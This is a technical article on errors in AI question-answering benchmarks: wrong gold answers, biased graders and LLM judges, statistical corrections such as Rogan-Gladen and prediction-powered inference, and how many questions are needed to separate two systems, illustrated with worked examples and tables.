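Better signals also account for how strong each model is. If strong models miss a question that weak models get right, the gold answer is suspect. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used tetrachoric correlation, a statistic for yes-or-no data, to select 50 questions for expert review. Up to 84% had flaws, including ambiguous wording, wrong gold answers and grading problems.

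Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built their method on a theory that designers of school and professional exams use. Its formula gives the probability that a model of ability θ matches the gold answer:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a × (θ − b))

Here σ is the S-shaped function that PEDANTS also uses, which rises from 0 to 1. The question's difficulty is b, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that a very weak model matches the gold answer is c, and d is the chance that a very strong one does. The value of d should be near 1 for a sound question and near 0 for a question with a wrong gold answer, because strong models give the true answer.

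Land and Bikel fit the formula to each question with d = 1 and again with d = 0, and compare how well each version explains the models' results. The invented example below uses c = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 0.

| Model | Ability θ | Chance of a match if d = 1 | Chance of a match if d = 0 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | match |
| Middling | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | no match |
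| Strong | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | no match |

If d = 1, the probability of these three results is 0.56 × 0.25 × 0.06, or about 0.008. If d = 0, it is 0.44 × 0.75 × 0.94, or about 0.31. The results are far more likely if d = 0, so the question goes on the list for review. In practice, Land and Bikel used 114 models and refitted a, b and c for each value of d.

The method was applied to seven benchmarks with about 21,000 questions. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels. Simply counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label did nearly as well, at 91.5%. GPT-5.4 judged which labels were wrong, and humans reviewed only the top cases.

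| Audit | How researchers chose what to check | Checked | Faulty | Overall error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | at random | 1,000 | 28 | yes, probably too low |
| *VersionRAG* | at random within categories | 120 | 2, and 2 partly | yes |
| *FineVerify* | program's flags among 200 questions | flagged cases only | 10 | a minimum for those 200 |
| *Physics* | two models agree against the gold answer | 157 | 6 | no |
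| Berriche and colleagues | most models disagree with the gold answer | 998 | 238 | no |
| *Fantastic Bugs* | correlation between results | 50 | up to 84% | no |
| Land and Bikel | item response theory | top 200 | 95% | no |

GPT-5.4 judged the label wrong or disputable for 81% of the 874 questions that the method flagged and for 3% (about 550) of the other 18,290. By these verdicts, the method missed about two fifths of the bad labels, even though most of its flags were correct.

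These benchmarks all offer a choice of answers, so a weak model can match a wrong label by luck. In open-domain question answering, a model is unlikely to match a wrong gold answer by chance, so all models will usually fail the question. Weak models should therefore beat strong ones less often on such questions, and a better sign of a wrong gold answer is many models giving the same rejected answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, looked for this in medical exams. They took the questions that all twelve of their models missed and selected those on which at least eight chose the same answer.

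### Who decides that an answer is wrong

Models are useful for finding suspicious gold answers, but letting them rewrite those answers on their own would often make the benchmark worse. If Berriche and colleagues had replaced every checked label with the models' majority answer, they would have fixed at most 238 errors and introduced about 653. In the physics set, the same policy would have fixed six errors and replaced about 150 sound answers with wrong ones. Land and Bikel call their list a queue for review and not a set of corrections. They found that GPT-5.4 sometimes judged a label correct when "subjective" would have been a better verdict, and that strong models sometimes give the same plausible wrong answer.

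Auditors also need a rule for doubtful cases. For *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, researchers changed a gold answer only if they could prove it wrong. They kept about 95 answers that a capable system disputed, and listed them. Their corrections came from questions where one system's confident answer was marked wrong, so they say the benchmark's overall error rate "remains unmeasured".

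Relabelling can also change how many answers a question has. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) selected 96 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and added four new ones. It found missing readings, false answers and rewritten questions that were still ambiguous. For other questions that AmbigQA counts as ambiguous, the extra answers fitted only if the question itself was changed.

The auditors often have a stake in the result. Haas and colleagues work for the company that makes Gemini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on their benchmark. But it also ranked first on the original, and its score rose by only 0.5 points. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points from their revision, near the low end of the seven models' gains, which ranged from 7.8 to 11.5 points. Neither result suggests favouritism, though audits by researchers with no model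 of their own would be more convincing.

### Corrected versions and older scores

Scores on a corrected benchmark aren't comparable with scores on the original. GPT-5.2 scores 43.3% on the revised Humanity's Last Exam and Gemini 3 Pro scores 40.4% on the original, but Gemini 3 Pro scores higher when both are tested on the same version, original or revised.

If only a gold answer has changed, researchers can regrade saved responses. If the question has changed, the model has to answer the new version, which may be impossible if its maker has withdrawn the model. *VersionRAG* reports scores based on the original gold answers, even though the researchers had found errors.

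Haas and colleagues ran all thirteen models on both versions of SimpleQA. The average score hardly changed, but four models' scores moved by more than chance would explain. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, while o4-mini gained 2.9. GPT-4o was one of the three models whose failures Haas and colleagues used to choose which questions to keep, so its score was bound to fall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was another, and the newer Claude models may share some of its gaps in knowledge. The score differences between the versions therefore reflect the choice of questions as well as the corrections.

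Correcting a benchmark also doesn't fix existing copies of its data. Land and Bikel traced some wrong labels to older benchmarks that later ones had reused without checking. Known errors can still be useful, because a model that matches many wrong labels may have seen them in training. In Land and Bikel's study, one model agreed with wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Publishing corrections to search benchmarks is risky because an agent might find them online. Chen and colleagues blocked all pages on Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored, and any content that revealed reference answers.

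Scores can also stop being comparable even when the gold answers don't change. Epoch AI, a research group that runs SimpleQA Verified itself, added an instruction on 27 August 2026 telling models that a guess is better than "I don't know", and retired its earlier scores. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. With it, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI also reports the percentage of correct answers instead of F1, so its current scores can't be compared directly with the leading 2025 score of 55.6%.

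## How grading and labelling errors change scores and rankings

The re-grading studies measured how often graders make mistakes, and the audits measured how often gold answers are wrong. From these rates, we can calculate how far a published score is from a system's true accuracy and whether the better system ranks higher.

### Measured and true accuracy

Two numbers describe a grader. Let a be the share of correct answers that it accepts and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A system with true accuracy T then gets this score:

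measured accuracy = T × a + (1 − T) × b

Solving for T gives a correction:

T = (measured accuracy − b) / (a − b)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. In the paper's example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its score is right only for a system with a true accuracy of 75%. Weaker systems score too high because they give the judge more wrong answers to accept, and stronger systems score too low.

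The table treats credit as acceptance and applies the formula to the error rates that Feng and colleagues measured when annotators looked up the facts themselves.

| Grader | a | b | Score if T = 40% | Score if T = 70% | Score if T = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.18 | 0.01 | 8% | 13% | 16% |
| BEM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 58% | 71% | 80% |
| LLM judge | 0.80 | 0.03 | 34% | 57% | 72% |

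BEM's score is almost right at 70%, but only because its two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out there. Its scores for the weakest and strongest systems are much too close together. If two systems face the same a and b, the formula gives:

measured gap = (a − b) × true gap

BEM therefore shrinks every gap to less than half its size, and the LLM judge shrinks it to about three quarters. Statisticians call a − b Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones.

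### Acceptance differs between systems

Correcting every system's score with the same a and b works only if the grader treats all systems alike. Scores published by Kamalloo and colleagues show that exact match does not treat them alike. Their human marking accepted every gold answer as correct, so b is 0 by construction, and dividing the exact-match score by the human score gives a.

| System | Exact match | People | Share of correct answers accepted (a) |
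|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 0.18 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 0.45 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 73.1% | 0.69 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% | 0.74 |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 0.78 |

InstructGPT prompted without examples and R2-D2 are equally accurate, so the 40-point gap between them on exact match comes entirely from how they write their answers. Correcting InstructGPT's score with R2-D2's acceptance rate gives 17%, which is 54 points too low, while correcting R2-D2's score with InstructGPT's rate gives an impossible score of almost 300%.

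Acceptance ranges only from 0.69 to 0.78 among the ten search-based systems, which is why exact match ranked them fairly well. But exact match would still give the same score to a system that is right 70% of the time with FiD-KD's acceptance rate and one that is right 62% of the time with DPR's.

LLM judges' errors also differ between the systems they grade. When InstructGPT graded its own answers, it accepted at least 30 of the 86 wrong ones, so b, the share of wrong answers accepted, was at least 0.35. Its score of 77.1% means it accepted 232 of the 301 answers, and so at most 202 of the 215 correct ones. It therefore made at least 43 mistakes, but the score was only 5.7 points too high because the mistakes partly cancelled out. The same judge scored DPR 3.7 points too low.

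### When a ranking survives

Grading errors should not change a ranking if the grader accepts correct answers at the same rate, a, for every system and wrong answers at the same rate, b, with a larger than b. The grading behind TREC's stable rankings probably came close to meeting this condition.

To rank two close competitors reliably, a grader has to accept correct answers at almost the same rate for both systems, and likewise for wrong answers. Suppose the grader never accepts a wrong answer, and one system is right 92% of the time and another 90%. If the grader accepts 88% of the first system's correct answers and 90% of the second's, both score 81.0%, and the two-point difference in accuracy disappears.

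The gap also has to be larger than the noise that comes from using a limited number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set that its makers could have used. The standard error of an accuracy score is then:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of questions)

For a system that scores 70% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the 95% interval is about 2.8 points either way. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If several questions share a topic or a passage, a system tends to get them right or wrong together, and the true standard error is larger. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error. The original SimpleQA has the same problem on a smaller scale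 because it includes a cluster of questions about Colombian municipalities.

Small gaps between models' scores can be uncertain even on a large benchmark. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-analysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not statistically significant. Chandrahas had only the total scores, and a question-by-question comparison might have shown some of these gaps to be significant.

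### The ceiling that wrong gold answers set

If a share w of the gold answers is wrong, a system that always gives the true answer scores 1 − w, even with a perfect grader. OpenAI estimates that roughly 3% of SimpleQA's gold answers are wrong, so such a system would score about 97%.

Wrong gold answers have little effect on the score, but they account for a larger share of apparent mistakes as systems improve. The table assumes that 3% of gold answers are wrong, that a system is as likely to answer those questions correctly as any others, and that it never gives the wrong gold answer.

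| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent mistakes that are really correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.9% | 7% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 21% |
| 95% | 92.2% | 36% |
| 97% | 94.1% | 49% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 75% |

At 70%, a researcher who reads the rejected answers will mostly find real errors. At 99%, three out of four are the benchmark's fault.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed at every attempt. On three benchmarks made from existing exercises, faulty questions, faulty gold answers or the grader caused 148 of the 152 apparent failures, and the model's own mistakes caused the other four. One benchmark, PHYBench, used a rule-based grader that gave no credit for a formula algebraically identical to the gold answer.

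The ranking on PHYBench changed too. After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 26.5% to 90.2%, Claude Fable 5 from 39.5% to 87.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 46.5% to 89.9%. GPT-5.6-Sol went from last to first, and the spread shrank from 20 points to less than three. The new order is not reliable, because the scores are very close and the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. They therefore removed faulty questions that had lowered its score, but not those that had lowered only the scores of the other two models.

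Wrong gold answers can also favour a system that repeats them. If a share w of a benchmark's gold answers is wrong and a system matches a share r of those, its score rises by w × r. Land and Bikel found a model that agreed with 78% of wrong labels, against 38% for similar models. On a benchmark with 3% wrong labels, that model would gain 1.2 points more than the similar models, enough to decide many leaderboard places. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* cites an earlier finding that label errors can lead people to choose the weaker model.

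### Why hard questions collect bad labels

Benchmark makers often keep only the questions that current models get wrong, so that the benchmark stays difficult. This filter also keeps questions whose gold answer is wrong, because correct answers to them are marked as errors.

Suppose that 300 of 10,000 candidate questions (3%) have wrong gold answers and that every model misses all of them. Suppose also that every model misses the same 3,880 (40%) of the 9,700 sound questions. A filter that keeps only the questions every model misses then keeps 4,180, of which 300, or 7.2%, have wrong gold answers. With stronger models, fewer sound questions pass the filter, so the share with wrong gold answers rises.

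| Sound questions that every model misses | Wrong gold answers among the questions kept | Highest honest score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | 93% |
| 10% | 24% | 76% |
| 2% | 61% | 39% |

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that other researchers had relabelled by hand. Of the 50,000 test images, 11.1% had wrong labels. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, the share was 61%. Guo's general formula is:

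share of bad labels kept = share of bad labels at the start × share of bad labels that survive / share of all items that survive

Guo's figures imply that about a fifth of the mislabelled images survived the filter, compared with 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones. The assumption that every mislabelled item survives is therefore too pessimistic for ImageNet, where classifiers often choose the same wrong label as the annotator. It is probably more accurate for open-domain question answering, where systems rarely match a wrong gold answer.

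The size of this effect varies among published benchmarks. Guo reports that 32% of the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard, a set built from images that one model failed, have no correct label. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high in benchmarks derived from ImageNet as in ImageNet itself. But in ImageNet-A, where people selected clear photographs after filtering, Guo found about 10% wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet. Checking by hand after filtering rather than before may therefore remove most of the extra errors. For one set of factual questions, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept only those that none of several open-weight models had answered correctly, and three annotators then verified each question and answer.

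### Correcting a score with a human-graded sample

People can't mark every answer, but they can mark a random sample, which shows how far off the automatic grader is on average. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses this to correct the score on the rest:

estimate = judge's score on the unmarked answers + (people's score on the sample − judge's score on the sample)

In this invented example, a system answers 4,000 questions. People mark a random 400 of its answers, and an LLM judge marks all 4,000.

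| The 400 sampled answers | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 244 | 36 | 280 |
| Wrong according to people | 6 | 114 | 120 |

Human graders score the sample at 70.0% and the judge scores it at 62.5%, 7.5 points too low. The judge scores the other 3,600 answers at 62.0%, so adding the 7.5 points gives an estimate of 69.5%. Averaged over many random samples, this estimate is correct whatever mistakes the judge makes.

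The uncertainty has two parts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for it, which in plainer notation is:

variance = p × (1 − p) / n + (e − d²) / m

n is the number of answers that only the judge marked, p is the share of those that it accepted, m is the number that people marked, e is the share of those m answers on which the judge and people disagree, and d is the difference between their scores. In the example, e is 42/400 = 0.105 and d is 0.075. The variance is 0.000065 + 0.000248 = 0.000313, the standard error is 1.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from 66.0% to 73.0%.

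A later version, PPI++, also chooses how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = people's score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on the unmarked answers − judge's score on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. The best value here is about 0.66.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 3,600 answers | 62.0% | 60.4% to 63.6% |
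| People alone, 400 answers | 70.0% | 65.5% to 74.5% |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 69.4% | 65.3% to 73.5% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 69.5% | 66.0% to 73.0% |
| PPI++ | 69.7% | 66.6% to 72.7% |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is centred on the wrong figure, and marking more answers with the same judge would only make it narrower. Without a judge, people would have to mark about 880 answers to match the precision of PPI++.

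Researchers disagree about which correction to use. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference gives narrower intervals than Rogan and Gladen's correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because it still works when the proportion of correct answers differs between the sample and the rest, as long as a and b stay the same, so a team could reuse one set of human marks for later systems. However, the older correction is more precise than human marking alone only if the judge is good enough. For a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, the threshold is about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was good enough.

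Reusing the marks is also risky because a and b often differ between systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. The table gives Gemma's lead in points. A negative figure means that Qwen appeared to be ahead.

| Subject | Judge | True lead | Judge alone | Shared Rogan–Gladen correction | PPI++, separate sample for each model |
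|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made every comparison worse than using the judge's raw marks, and none of its intervals contained the true value. The correction divides by a − b, so a small mismatch causes a large error when a − b is small. In biology, a − b for Mistral Large was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 on Qwen's. These judges were much weaker than the LLM judges that Feng and colleagues tested, so the example is extreme. But the shared correction also failed in mathematics, where the difference in a − b between the two models was small enough to be due to chance. Separate samples gave the right order in biology but exaggerated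 the lead.

No correction can be more accurate than the human marks it uses. If the annotators only compare each answer with the gold answer, the corrected score still contains the gold answer's errors. If they look up the facts, as Feng and colleagues' annotators did, their marks also correct for wrong gold answers. The sample of answers they mark must be random too. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results, so a team can't simply mark the answers that look suspicious.

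### Separating two systems two points apart

The number of questions needed to compare two systems depends on how often they differ. Miller's formula, for a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is approximately:

questions needed = 7.85 × variance of the difference per question / (gap)²

In Miller's example, the variance is 1/9, and detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, while a two-point gap takes about 2,180. The example uses fractional scores, such as a model's probability of giving the right answer. With right-or-wrong marks, the variance nearly equals the share of questions that exactly one of the two systems gets right.

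Suppose two systems have true accuracies of 70% and 72%, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions. If both answer the same questions, reliably detecting the gap takes about 3,900 questions, even with perfect grading. If they answer different questions, each needs about 8,100. NQ-Open, with 3,610 test questions, and SimpleQA Verified, with 1,000, both have fewer than that. If the 20% figure stays the same and both systems answer the same 1,000 questions, the smallest gap that can be reliably detected is about four points.

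An LLM judge can reduce the human work. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb for a large supply of machine-marked answers:

human marks needed with a judge ≈ human marks needed without one × (1 − R²)

R² is the square of the correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks. For the judge in the worked example, it is about 0.60 on a single system's answers. A comparison of two systems depends instead on the R² between the judge's and people's values for the difference in the systems' marks on each question, which can be much lower. If this judge's errors on the two systems are independent, that R² is about 0.42, because some of the differences in its marks come from its own errors. People would then have to mark both systems' answers to about 2,300 questions, 4,600 answers in all, to detect the two-point gap.
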